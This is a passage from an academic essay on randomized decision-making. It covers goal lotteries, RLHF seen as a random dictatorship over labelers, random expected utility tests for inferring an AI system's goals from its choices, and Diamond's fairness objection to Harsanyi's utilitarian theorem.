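Their central assumption is that utility is linear. A list of k numbers, or features, describes each answer in its context, and person n has a list of weights θₙ on those features. For a query z, let α_z be the features of one answer minus the features of the other, so that α_z·θₙ is how much n gains if the model gives the first answer instead of the second. A model with parameter θ gives the first answer with probability σ(α_z·θ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Compared with a model that answers by tossing a coin, person n's welfare is

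Uₙ(θ) = E[α_z·θₙ (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)]

averaged over the queries the model will meet. Since θₙ is the same for every query, it comes out of the average:

Uₙ(θ) = θₙ·ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = E[α_z (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)]

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact. It plays much the same role as the occupancy measure, because if two systems have the same expected impact, each person's expected welfare is the same under both. Drawing one person to decide everything therefore gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each query.

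Their Theorem 3 gives the conditions under which a single parameter can replace the lottery. The impacts that models can reach or approach form a convex solid with flat faces. The ideal model for one person answers every query without randomness, so its impact is at a corner. Models with finite parameters always keep some randomness, so they can't reach the surface, but they can reach every point inside. The expected impact of a random dictatorship is a weighted average of corners. If that average lies inside the solid, a single parameter reproduces everyone's expected welfare exactly. If it lies on the surface, single models can get arbitrarily close to it but never reach it.

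For example, suppose every query has one answer that Ana prefers by 1 and another that Ben prefers by 1, and the draw picks Ana with probability 3/4. A single model matches the draw by giving Ana's answer 3/4 of the time, which requires a parameter of ln 3, about 1.1. If the draw always picked Ana, the parameter would have to be infinite.

Proposition 4 in the same paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training pools their choices without regard to who made them. Let μ_z be the share of choices for the first answer to query z. Training reaches a stationary point when

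E[(μ_z − σ(α_z·θ)) α_z] = 0

If the queries in training and in use have the same distribution, this condition gives the model the same impact as a procedure that answers each query by picking one of the people who labeled it and copying that person's choice. If people's choices also contain no noise and each person's share of the labels is the same on every query, the model's expected welfare equals that of a random dictatorship. A company that trains a model this way therefore sets the odds of a lottery when it chooses which labelers to hire, even if it never intended to run one.

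The equivalence with a truthful lottery is exact only without noise. When choices are noisy, labelers can gain by exaggerating. A labeler who answers as though her preferences were twice as strong pulls the model further toward them, and tripling their strength would pull it further still.

### How much welfare the draw gives up

A single model that matches a random dictatorship also has the same failures. By Proposition 3, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, whatever odds it gives each person, provided that the impacts vary in at least two dimensions and the total counts more than one person. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the danger arises when one person or a small group has a strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference for the opposite. The lottery will usually pick someone from the majority, who then imposes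 a large loss on the minority for a small gain.

The loss can also occur with two evenly matched people. Suppose a system must answer yes or no to two questions, and a no is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben.

| Question | Value of yes to Ana | Value of yes to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 | −9 |
| Two | 9 | −11 |

Ana would answer yes to both questions and Ben no to both. A fair draw is therefore worth 10 to Ana and −10 to Ben, the same as tossing a coin for each answer. Answering yes to question one and no to question two gives them 11 and −9, so both are better off. Neither the draw nor the single model that replaces it achieves any of this improvement.

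Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the size of this loss using four datasets of real choices between pairs of options. They fitted a list of feature weights to each person's choices and assumed the model would face the recorded queries. They then compared the total welfare from a random dictatorship with equal odds to the highest total any model could achieve. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the share of people who favor the more popular option and the share who favor the other.

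| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost by the random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which recipient should get donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The draw loses less where people agree more, but this pattern rests on only four datasets, which differ greatly in size. The food data come from 19 people who made 45 choices each, while the language-model data cover 2,387 annotators. The trolley figure is probably the least reliable. In a check on 200 of the trolley respondents, the fitted linear preferences predicted only about 60% of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with about 88% for kidneys.

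In the language model data, the random dictatorship, the model that maximized total welfare, and the model trained on pooled feedback each left some annotators worse off than coin-flip answers would have. Across the four datasets, though, the random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly when choices were nearly free of noise.

### Equal welfare from different runs

All these welfare figures are averages over separate queries, so the value of one answer can't depend on another. If the instrument's two slots arrived as two queries, a single model that matched the fair draw would book each for Ana with probability 1/2. She would get both slots, and finish her project, only a quarter of the time. Theorem 3 would apply again if one query covered the whole schedule and the model chose between giving both slots to Ana and giving both to Ben. This would solve the problem much as adding the calendar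 to the state did for the memoryless policy.

Even when every query has its own value, the two systems produce different runs. Suppose a run has 100 queries and Ana and Ben disagree on all of them. Ana gets her way on 50 on average under either system. Under the goal lottery, she gets her way on all 100 or on none. Under the single model, she gets her way on between 40 and 60 in about 96% of runs, and the chance that she gets her way on all 100 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

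The single model doesn't have to give each answer as often as the draw would. Impact is the sum of contributions from all the queries, so the model can side with Ana more often than the draw would on one kind of query and less often on another without changing anyone's expected welfare. An observer who checked only expected welfare couldn't tell this model from the goal lottery, although in most runs the model never pursues one person's goal from start to finish.

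## What choices a goal lottery produces

An observer who knows nothing about the system's design can still offer it options and count what it chooses. Suppose each episode begins with a menu, meaning a finite set of options from which the system must pick one, and the goal lottery makes a fresh draw every time. Over many episodes with the same menu D, the frequency of option x is

P(x from D) = the sum of λᵢ over every goal i that ranks x highest in D

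If the draw is fair and the agent can book either both slots for Ana or both for Ben, it chooses each booking with frequency 1/2. Adding a joint project worth 0.6 to each person doesn't change these frequencies, because the project ranks first under neither goal.

In *Random Expected Utility* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer studied choice frequencies of this kind for menus of gambles. In their model, an agent draws a utility function at random and then chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. They proved that choice frequencies can come from such a draw exactly when they are monotone, extreme, linear and mixture continuous.

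### Four conditions on the frequencies

Frequencies are monotone if adding an option to a menu never makes the system choose an existing option more often. A goal lottery meets this condition because adding an option can't move an existing one to the top of any goal's ranking. If the system gave Ana the slots in 50% of episodes, and in 60% once the joint project was also available, no lottery over fixed goals could explain the increase.

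The system's choices are extreme if it never chooses an option that is a mixture of other options on the menu. Suppose the menu contains Ana's booking, Ben's booking and a ready-made coin toss between them. Ana's booking ranks above the toss under her goal, and Ben's booking ranks above it under his, so the system never chooses the toss, whereas the laboratory director would choose it every time.

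*Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) shows that none of the four conditions is redundant by describing rules that each break only one. One rule applies to options that differ only in their chance of winning a prize. Given chances of 0, 0.5 and 1, it picks the lowest half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The rule isn't extreme, because it sometimes picks the option with a chance of 0.5, which is an even mixture of the other two, but it meets the other three conditions.

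Linearity is the counterpart of the independence axiom for choice frequencies. If every option on the menu is mixed with the same gamble z, in the same proportion, the frequencies must stay the same:

P(x from D) = P(px + (1 − p)z from pD + (1 − p)z)

where pD + (1 − p)z is the menu after the mixing. Suppose a power cut will stop all work with probability 0.3, whichever booking the system makes. Under each goal, the power cut multiplies every option's expected utility by 0.7 and adds the same constant, so the best option stays best and the system still books Ana in half of all episodes. A system that booked Ana with a frequency equal to her chance of success would break the condition. If that chance was 0.9, the power cut would lower it to 0.63, and the frequency would fall with it.

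For an agent with one utility function and no ties, every choice frequency is 0 or 1, and linearity amounts to independence. An agent that chooses its goal by lottery can also have linear frequencies, even though no single utility function ranks its options. Linearity still rules out Allais's pattern. In Stefánsson's version with small sums, an agent that draws from expected-utility goals would have to choose the sure £2,400 as often as it chose the matching option in the second pair, where each option has only a 34% chance of coming into play.

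Mixture continuity rules out sudden jumps in choice frequencies. Suppose the system must decide both who gets the instrument and a side question, and a random device will make only one of the answers count. As the chance that the side question counts shrinks to zero, the frequencies for the instrument must approach what they would be without the side question. Gul and Pesendorfer's example of a rule that violates this condition picks each of two gambles half the time when they are the only options, but always picks the same one when a side question has any chance of counting.

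The theorem assumes that ties have probability zero, and a lottery over a few fixed goals cannot guarantee this. Under Ana's goal, for instance, giving Ben both slots ties with splitting them. In their supplement, Gul and Pesendorfer let the agent draw a second utility function to choose among the tied options. If the second function almost never produces ties, the frequencies still meet all four conditions.

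### Working back to the goals

An observer can also infer from the frequencies how likely each goal is and how strongly it favours one outcome over another. Suppose the observer offers a choice between the joint project, worth 0.6, and a gamble that completes Ana's project with probability q and otherwise wastes the slots. With Ben's goal, the agent always chooses the joint project. With Ana's goal, it chooses the joint project when q is below 0.6 and the gamble when q is above 0.6. The frequency of the gamble therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 as q rises past 0.6. The observer can read the joint project's utility to Ana from the value of q at which the jump occurs, and the probability of her goal from the size of the jump.

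Menus without gambles can be much less informative. For example, suppose goal lotteries X and Y each have two equally likely goals, which rank the same four outcomes from best to worst. In X, the rankings are a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c. In Y, they are a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. Both lotteries choose a over b half the time and c over d half the time, and always choose a or b over c or d. An observer who offered every possible menu of these outcomes would see no difference between X and Y.

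Gambles separate them. Each option in the next table is a coin toss between two outcomes.

| Gamble | Frequency under lottery X | Frequency under lottery Y |
|---|---|---|
| a on heads, c on tails | 1/2 | 0 |
| a on heads, d on tails | 0 | 1/2 |
| b on heads, c on tails | 0 | 1/2 |
| b on heads, d on tails | 1/2 | 0 |

The gambles distinguish lottery X from lottery Y because one goal determines both the choice between a and b and the choice between c and d. In lottery X, the goal that ranks a above b also ranks c above d, while in lottery Y it ranks d above c. Offering the two choices separately within one episode would reveal the same difference. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) recommends this kind of data, on joint choices from several menus, when ordinary choice frequencies don't determine the distribution of preferences.

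In general, different distributions of preferences can produce the same choice frequencies, but *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes random expected utility as a notable exception. If the options are gambles and every preference obeys expected utility, only one distribution fits the frequencies. When preferences depart from expected utility, the distribution is unique only for some classes of preferences. An observer who wants to infer an AI system's goals from its choices therefore has to assume something about the form of those goals.

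Ties weaken the result further, because an agent that was indifferent to everything and broke ties by tossing a coin between Ana's ranking and Ben's would make the same choices as the goal lottery. *Disentangling strict and weak choice in random expected utility models* (Piermont, 2022) shows that when a tie-breaking rule also affects choices, the choice frequencies narrow down the possible models but don't always identify a single one.

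### A cycle that no goal contains

Frequencies that meet all four conditions can still look incoherent. Suppose three equally likely goals rank three projects in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b.

| Menu | Goal a, b, c | Goal b, c, a | Goal c, a, b | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | a | a 2/3, b 1/3 |
| b or c | b | b | c | b 2/3, c 1/3 |
| a or c | a | c | c | c 2/3, a 1/3 |
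| a, b or c | a | b | c | 1/3 each |

The system chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, each in two out of three episodes. If the observer assumed that the more frequent choice was the preferred one, the system's preferences would seem to form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The same pattern occurs in Condorcet's paradox, where majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The cycle does not appear within any single episode, because every goal ranks the projects in a consistent order.

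The cycle appears only if every goal has a probability below 1/2. The system chooses a over b unless it draws the goal b, c, a, so the frequency of a is 1 minus that goal's probability. The other two pairs work the same way. Ana's and Ben's goals alone could never form such a cycle. If one were likelier, every majority would match it, and under a fair draw there would be a majority only where both goals agreed.

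### Randomizing on purpose

The director, who prefers the toss to either direct award, could also produce an even record over a hundred episodes from one stable preference, perhaps based on fairness. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, suggested that varying choices can come from such preferences. Someone who prefers a mixture of two gambles to either gamble alone has a reason to choose sometimes one and sometimes the other.

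*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general model. The agent considers every way of randomizing over the menu, works out the final chance of each outcome, and picks the randomization whose chances it ranks highest. Randomizing has no value for the agent beyond those chances. One formula in the paper multiplies two expected utilities. If the director scores arrangements by Ana's chance of finishing times Ben's, a direct award to either one scores 0 and a fair toss scores 1/4.

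This director and an agent that picks its goal by lottery choose differently when the menu includes an imperfect raffle. The raffle gives both slots to Ana with probability 0.49, to Ben with probability 0.49, and to nobody with probability 0.02.

| Menu | Frequency of Ana's booking under the goal lottery | Frequency of Ana's booking under the director |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's booking or the raffle | 0.50 | 0.02 |
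| Ana's booking, Ben's booking or the raffle | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the director can't book Ben directly, the raffle is the only way to give him a chance, so she chooses it about 98% of the time. When she can, she tosses a fair coin between booking Ana and booking Ben and ignores the raffle. Adding Ben's booking therefore makes her choose Ana's booking much more often. An agent using the goal lottery chooses Ana's booking in half of all episodes whether or not Ben's is available, because Ana's goal always ranks it first and Ben's goal never does.

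An observer can first test the agent by adding an option and checking whether the agent then chooses another one more often. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that any agent in their model with continuous preferences will do this on some menu, unless it randomizes only between options it considers equally good. This happens because two options can be worth choosing together even when neither is worth choosing alone. They also prove that if such an agent's choice frequencies are linear, a single expected-utility function explains its choices and all its randomness comes from ties.

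A small change to the options can reveal whether an agent randomizes because its options are tied. If Ana's project succeeds with probability 0.99 instead of 1, an agent that gives Ana and Ben equal weight stops randomizing and always books Ben, while an agent that chooses its goal by lottery still books Ana half the time.

A cycle does not help distinguish the lottery from deliberate randomizing. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if the system chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it chooses a over c at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The three-goal lottery violates this requirement, and so does every agent in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues that randomizes for reasons other than ties.

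In the first test, a rise in frequency rules out a goal lottery but doesn't establish deliberate randomizing. People sometimes choose an option more often after someone adds an inferior version of it, which is inconsistent with both models. And Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that an agent can randomize on purpose and still pass the test if it is directly rewarded for spreading its choices.

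### Asking again within an episode

The second test is to ask the same question several times in one episode. An agent that chooses its goal by lottery keeps that goal until the episode ends, so it gives the same answer each time unless the goal ranks the answers equally. An agent that randomizes afresh at every question will usually vary its answers. With even odds between two answers, it gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but ten identical answers only one time in 512. Only one answer, chosen at random afterwards, should count, since otherwise a single goal might favour varied answers.

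If an agent's answers to the same question vary within an episode, it did not draw one goal for the whole episode. Constant answers are weaker evidence, because an agent that randomizes on purpose could toss a coin once and remember the result. Similarly, a single policy with perfect recall can reproduce the runs of a goal lottery.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, ran a version of this test on 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on a four-sided die. Some questions were easy because one gamble was clearly better. In one of the hard questions, one gamble paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the other paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar.

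In the first part, the students answered each of ten questions four times, spread among the others, without being told that questions would repeat. One of those times, they could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin between the two gambles. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing from the instructions that the questions would repeat. Agranov and Ortoleva paid each student for one randomly selected round from the two parts, which removed the incentive to build a varied portfolio.

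When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on hard questions. In both parts, at most 6% of students changed an answer to an easy question or to one where one gamble was better by any reasonable standard.

Agranov and Ortoleva compared these results with a version of random expected utility in which a person's utility function can change between distant questions but stays fixed when a question is repeated immediately. A goal lottery behaves this way if a run of repetitions counts as one episode. Only 18 students (23%) changed answers in the first part and never in the second. Three of them had paid for the coin, which no expected-utility agent would do, because a toss can at best tie with the better option. The other 15 fit the model, but their answers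 could also come from people with stable preferences who sometimes make mistakes and don't reconsider when asked again immediately.

Deliberate randomizing fits more of the students. Forty-nine of them (61%) changed answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they came in a row. Almost everyone who changed answers when the repetitions came in a row acknowledged it in a later questionnaire, and 79% described it as deliberate, often mentioning hedging or diversification. In a follow-up with stakes ten times as high, half the participants changed their answer to a single question asked three times. In another follow-up, where they chose between ways of dividing money among participants, 42% did.

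Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent changes and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained them. People randomized more when there was a conflict between prominent features of the gambles, such as the probabilities of their most extreme outcomes.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that some people's utility functions change from one question to the next, even when they know the questions are identical. An agent that drew a new goal for every question would also give varying answers. The option to pay for a coin toss helps separate this agent from one that prefers to randomize, because an agent that has just drawn a goal has no reason to pay for a toss. In the experiment, 29% of the students paid for one at least once, mostly on hard questions.

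## Diamond's objection: why fairness can favour the draw

The laboratory director would rather toss a coin than award the slots outright to Ana or to Ben. An expected-utility agent that cares only about who gets the instrument cannot have this preference. Diamond (1967) defended such a preference in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short reply to a theorem about how a society should rank its options.

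### Harsanyi's theorem and the indivisible good

The theorem comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns gambles over social states, each of which is a full description of everyone's situation. In the version that Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out, it has three premises: each person's preferences over the gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, society's preferences satisfy them too, and society respects unanimity. Respecting unanimity means that society is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and prefers the first if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the second. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b:

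W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be, and they change whenever someone rescales a person's utility function. Mongin and Pivato also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem's utility functions represent how people rank gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Diamond's objection applies whatever the utilities measure, because Diamond rejects the premise that society's preferences obey the independence axiom.

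Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate Diamond's example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. One policy gives the good to A, and the other decides between A and B by a fair coin toss. The government gives both citizens' interests equal weight, so it is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. By Harsanyi's theorem, the two policies are then equally good. Diamond thought that a government could reasonably prefer the coin toss because it gives B a "fair shake". He accepted independence as a rule for a person's own choices, but thought that a society could also care about how it reaches a result.

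In the laboratory, equal weights likewise make the toss as good as either direct award. Yet the toss gives Ben an even chance of finishing his project, while choosing Ana outright gives him none. The weighted sum doesn't reflect this difference, because Ana loses as much chance as Ben gains.

### The conflict with independence

Let a stand for Ana getting both slots and b for Ben getting both. The symbol ~ means "exactly as good as" and ≻ means "better than".

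1. a ~ b, because the director has no reason to favour either person.
2. ½a + ½b ~ ½b + ½b, by independence, which lets her mix each side of line 1 with b in equal parts.
3. ½b + ½b = b, because a toss that Ben wins on either side simply gives him the slots.
4. ½a + ½b ~ b, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ½a + ½b ~ a, from lines 1 and 4.

The director believes that ½a + ½b ≻ a, which contradicts line 5.

Exact ties are rare, so it matters that the conflict survives without one. Suppose that Ana's project would certainly succeed and Ben's would succeed with probability 0.98, which makes a slightly better than b. Mixing both sides of a ≻ b with a gives

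½a + ½a ≻ ½b + ½a

so a direct award to Ana is better than the toss. In numbers, the award scores 1 and the toss 0.99. But someone who wanted the toss when the projects were equally promising would probably still want it here. In fact she has to want it for some small difference between the projects, unless her ranking jumps as soon as the tie breaks.

Epstein and Segal turn the director's preference into a general axiom they call randomization preference. If society is indifferent between two options, but at least one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, then society must rank an even mixture of the two above either one. Line 5 shows that no expected-utility society with such a conflict can satisfy this axiom. The axiom does not apply when everyone is indifferent between the options, because a direct choice would then ignore nobody's interest.

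### A weaker principle that the toss also breaks

Some theories of rational choice reject independence to allow Allais's pattern. Many of them still rule out the director's preference, because it also violates a weaker principle, State Dominance. A state is one way the uncertainty could turn out, here heads or tails. Under State Dominance, one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state.

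| Option | Heads | Tails | Ana's chance before the toss | Ben's chance before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award to Ana | Ana finishes | Ana finishes | 1 | 0 |
| Award to Ben | Ben finishes | Ben finishes | 0 | 1 |
| Fair toss | Ana finishes | Ben finishes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the coin lands heads, the toss and the award to Ana have the same outcome. If it lands tails, the toss leads to Ben finishing, which the director considers just as good as Ana finishing. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other in both states, so by State Dominance they are equally good. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it applies to any theory that assigns values to outcomes and then combines them, provided that a gamble between equally good outcomes is worth the same as either of them.

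Rank-dependent utility theory is one such theory, and it permits Allais's pattern. It values a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of that improvement's probability. The toss has two equally good outcomes, so there is no improvement to add, and the toss has the same value as a direct award.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give a harder case with three people. Suppose the director can award the slots to Ana, whose project would be worth 1, or toss a coin between Ben and a third applicant, Carl. Organizing the toss reduces the value of the winner's project to 0.98. The award to Ana therefore has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. A director who wants to spread chances as evenly as she can may still choose the toss, because it gives a chance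 to two people instead of one.

She then knows in advance that however the coin lands, she will get a result she ranks below one she could have had for certain, and she may be tempted to go back on the toss after it lands. I think most readers will find this harder to accept than the original example, but it follows from the same concern, because equal chances should be worth a loss of 0.02 if they are worth anything.

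### What the toss could add

The philosopher John Broome explained the value of such a draw in 1990 by appealing to claims. A person has a claim to a good, in his sense, if others owe it to her in particular, and fairness requires them to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Ana and Ben have equal claims. The only way to satisfy both equally is to let neither project finish, which would be perfectly fair but wasteful. A draw avoids the waste and gives each of them an equal chance, which is a surrogate for equal satisfaction.

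This account explains why a draw isn't always appropriate. If Ana had reserved the instrument months ago and Ben had only just asked for it, a coin toss would be unfair to Ana. The account also implies that a draw doesn't remove all the unfairness, because the loser's claim was as strong as the winner's and remains unsatisfied.

Impartiality is another reason for the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson describe equal chances as a natural way to treat people impartially when they can't share a good. But a director who is honestly indifferent shows no bias by simply naming Ana. The toss can prove that the director was honest, or protect Ben from a bias she hasn't noticed in herself. These benefits are consequences of the toss, so they can be counted in ordinary expected utility, just like the benefit of stopping Ben from sabotaging the instrument.

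Bradley and Stefánsson's own proposal, developed in a 2015 paper, is that chances are valuable in themselves and have diminishing marginal value. Raising a person's probability of getting a good from 0 to 1/2 is then worth more to that person than raising it from 1/2 to 1. If a chance p of finishing is worth √p, for example, a half chance is worth about 0.71, so the toss provides about 1.41 in total and a direct award provides 1. A director who only wanted to maximize the total would choose the toss. If she also cared about equality, she would have a further reason to choose it, because chances would be among the goods to distribute.

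The result depends on the shape of the curve. For someone who strongly dislikes risk, a chance p might be worth only p². Two half chances would then add up to 0.5, and the same director would award the slots directly.

Bradley and Stefánsson find support for diminishing value in a problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of 1/3, than on black, whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Diminishing value would explain this. If a chance p is worth √p, a known chance of 1/3 is worth about 0.58. A bettor who thought the other 60 balls were equally likely to be all green or all black would value the bet on black at 0.41, the average of 0 and 0.82. But other theories also explain the pattern, and evidence about how people bet on urns can't establish that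 a director ought to give Ben a chance.

Accepting this account would also change the example, because Ana and Ben have so far been expected-utility agents, who value a half chance of a good exactly half as much as the good itself. If chances have diminishing value for them, Harsanyi's premise about individuals fails along with his premise about society.

According to Ma and Safra's *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (2016), Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted randomizing could make a choice fairer. He also said it would be superfluous, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone. Ma and Safra imagine an impartial observer who doesn't know which person she will be. They prove that, under a few other conditions, she can't strictly prefer the toss if she treats the imaginary lottery over identities and a real lottery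 over actions alike. A defender of the toss therefore has to hold that real chances count for more than imaginary ones. This seems easy to accept, since Ben can use a real chance at the instrument but would take little comfort in the thought that he might have been born as Ana.

### Writing the draw into the outcome

The proof treats the toss as a mixture of a and b, the same two outcomes that direct awards produce. The most common way to keep independence, which Broome also defended, is to deny that the outcomes are the same. If it matters that Ana won the slots in a fair draw, then "Ana gets both slots after a fair draw" and "Ana gets both slots by direct award" are different outcomes, and the director can value them differently.

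Suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to a project that finishes after a direct award, whoever owns it, and 1.1 to one that finishes after a fair draw. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.1, and a direct award has 1. She satisfies independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two direct awards. She also satisfies State Dominance, because the toss now has the better outcome on both heads and tails. Harsanyi's framework allows outcomes to be described this way, since a social state can include any fact about people's situations.

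Whether this also rescues his weighted sum depends on who benefits from the fairness. Suppose that losing a fair draw is worth 0.1 to the loser, who at least had a chance, and losing to a direct award is worth 0. With equal weights, the toss scores

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55

and a direct award scores 0.5. The sum now favours the toss. But suppose that Ana and Ben care only about finishing, and the director considers fairness good in itself. Ana and Ben are then both indifferent between "Ana gets both slots after a fair draw" and "Ana gets both slots by direct award", while the director prefers the first. She has kept independence and broken the unanimity premise, so the theorem no longer applies to her.

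The main complaint about this method is that it can make any preferences satisfy the axiom, which would then rule nothing out. Someone who shows Allais's pattern can say that getting £0 after turning down a certain £2,400 is a worse outcome than getting £0 when the odds were always poor. Someone who prefers the toss only on Tuesdays can include the day of the week in the description of each outcome. The same problem arose with utility functions that reward a system for doing whatever it does.

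Broome's answer was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness passes this test, and the day of the week normally doesn't. This restriction gives the independence axiom content again, but we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can apply the axiom. A person who thinks fair draws matter and a person who thinks they don't will describe the outcomes differently, and both can satisfy independence, so the axiom can't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Diamond.

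A second answer is that the axiom still constrains the director after she has redescribed the outcomes. If a fair toss raises the value of a finished project from 1 to 1.1, and an unfinished project is worth 0, she should accept the toss if the winner's project has a probability of success above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Adding the earlier power cut, which stops all work with probability 0.3, should leave this threshold unchanged. If she then would not accept any loss of reliability for the toss, she would violate independence under her own descriptions.

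This test works because a power cut doesn't stop a draw from being fair, but it fails if the outcomes include each person's exact chance. Under the toss, one possible outcome is "Ana finishes after a half chance". Once the power cut is possible, her chance of finishing is only 0.35, so that outcome can't occur. To apply independence, the director would have to rank contradictory gambles, such as one that gives Ana a 0.35 probability of "finishing after a half chance" or one that makes that outcome certain. The director could try to imagine such gambles, but nobody could offer her one, so none of her choices could show that she had ranked them incoherently.

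The director still needs exact chances if fairness comes in degrees. A label such as "fair draw" can't explain why she might prefer a 60–40 draw to a direct award and an even draw to both. A theory that lets agents value chances directly avoids the impossible gambles, because it pairs each outcome only with chances that could produce it. But without further constraints, it permits almost any attitude to chance. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or give up State Dominance, since either would allow her preference.

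### Running a lottery and preferring one

Independence constrains preferences, and a system can run a lottery without preferring it to anything. The system has no ranking before the draw that could violate the axiom, and once it has drawn a goal, it ranks the winner's booking above a toss. An agent that gives Ana and Ben equal weight doesn't violate independence by tossing a coin either, because it is indifferent between their bookings.

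The violation begins with a strict preference, which an agent reveals by what it will give up. Suppose an agent can book Ana or Ben directly, or use a toss that lowers the winner's chance of success to 0.98, and has no other way to randomize. The agent with equal weights refuses the toss, as does the agent that chooses its goal by lottery once it has drawn either goal, but the director accepts it.

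Bradley and Stefánsson point out that anyone with her preference also cares about timing. She wants to decide who gets the slots on heads and who gets them on tails before she learns how the coin landed, because a toss whose result she already knows can't give anyone a chance. An indifferent agent has no reason to care about the order.

A designer can install a goal lottery without sharing the director's preference. She may want people to report their goals honestly, or expect the loser to accept a draw more readily than a decision. If she installs it because she thinks fair chances are worth some loss to the projects, her own preferences violate independence, at least as long as the outcomes are only lists of finished projects. The system she builds would also violate independence only if she let it choose between holding a draw and awarding the slots directly, and gave it a policy of choosing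 the draw even when that set both projects back.

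## Formulas that rank the draw above its results

A director who prefers the toss can still rank her options by an exact formula. She needs a function W that combines everyone's utilities into one score and dislikes inequality, meaning that it scores an equal split of a given total above an unequal one. She also has to decide whether to apply W to people's chances or to their results. An ex ante formula works out each person's expected utility and then applies W:

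W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ])

An ex post formula applies W to each possible result and then takes the average:

E[W(u₁, …, uₙ)]

### Averaging before or after

Two simple choices of W are the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off person, and the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their utilities. Under a fair draw, Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 1/2. Both functions give 1/2 for these values, so the draw scores 1/2 ex ante. It scores 0 ex post, because either result gives one person 1 and the other 0, and both functions give 0 for those values. Choosing Ana outright scores 0 both ex ante and ex post.

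The table adds a shared gamble, in which both projects finish if a coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails, and a joint project worth 0.4 to each person. The minimum and the geometric mean give the same scores in every row.

| Arrangement | Expected utility to Ana and Ben | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slots for Ana | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair draw | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
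| Shared gamble | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Joint project | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) compares the first three arrangements and finds it intuitive that the draw is better than the direct award and the shared gamble is better than the draw. Neither kind of formula gives this ranking, because the ex ante formulas score the draw and the shared gamble equally, and the ex post formulas score the draw and the direct award equally. A plain sum of utilities scores all three equally.

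Ana and Ben both prefer the draw to the joint project, but the ex post formulas rank the draw lower. The ex ante formulas follow Ana and Ben's preference, but they rank the draw above the joint project while ranking both of the draw's possible results below the joint project. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any formula that penalizes inequality in people's utilities must either violate the expected-utility axioms for society or go against some unanimous preferences.

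### Three ways to loosen independence

Epstein and Segal replace independence with a weaker axiom, mixture symmetry. If society is indifferent between p and q, it must also be indifferent between

αp + (1 − α)q and (1 − α)p + αq

for every probability α. A director who is indifferent between Ana and Ben must therefore find a draw that gives Ana a 2/3 chance exactly as good as one that gives Ben a 2/3 chance. Otherwise she would show a bias that her indifference had ruled out. Independence goes further and makes both draws exactly as good as a direct award.

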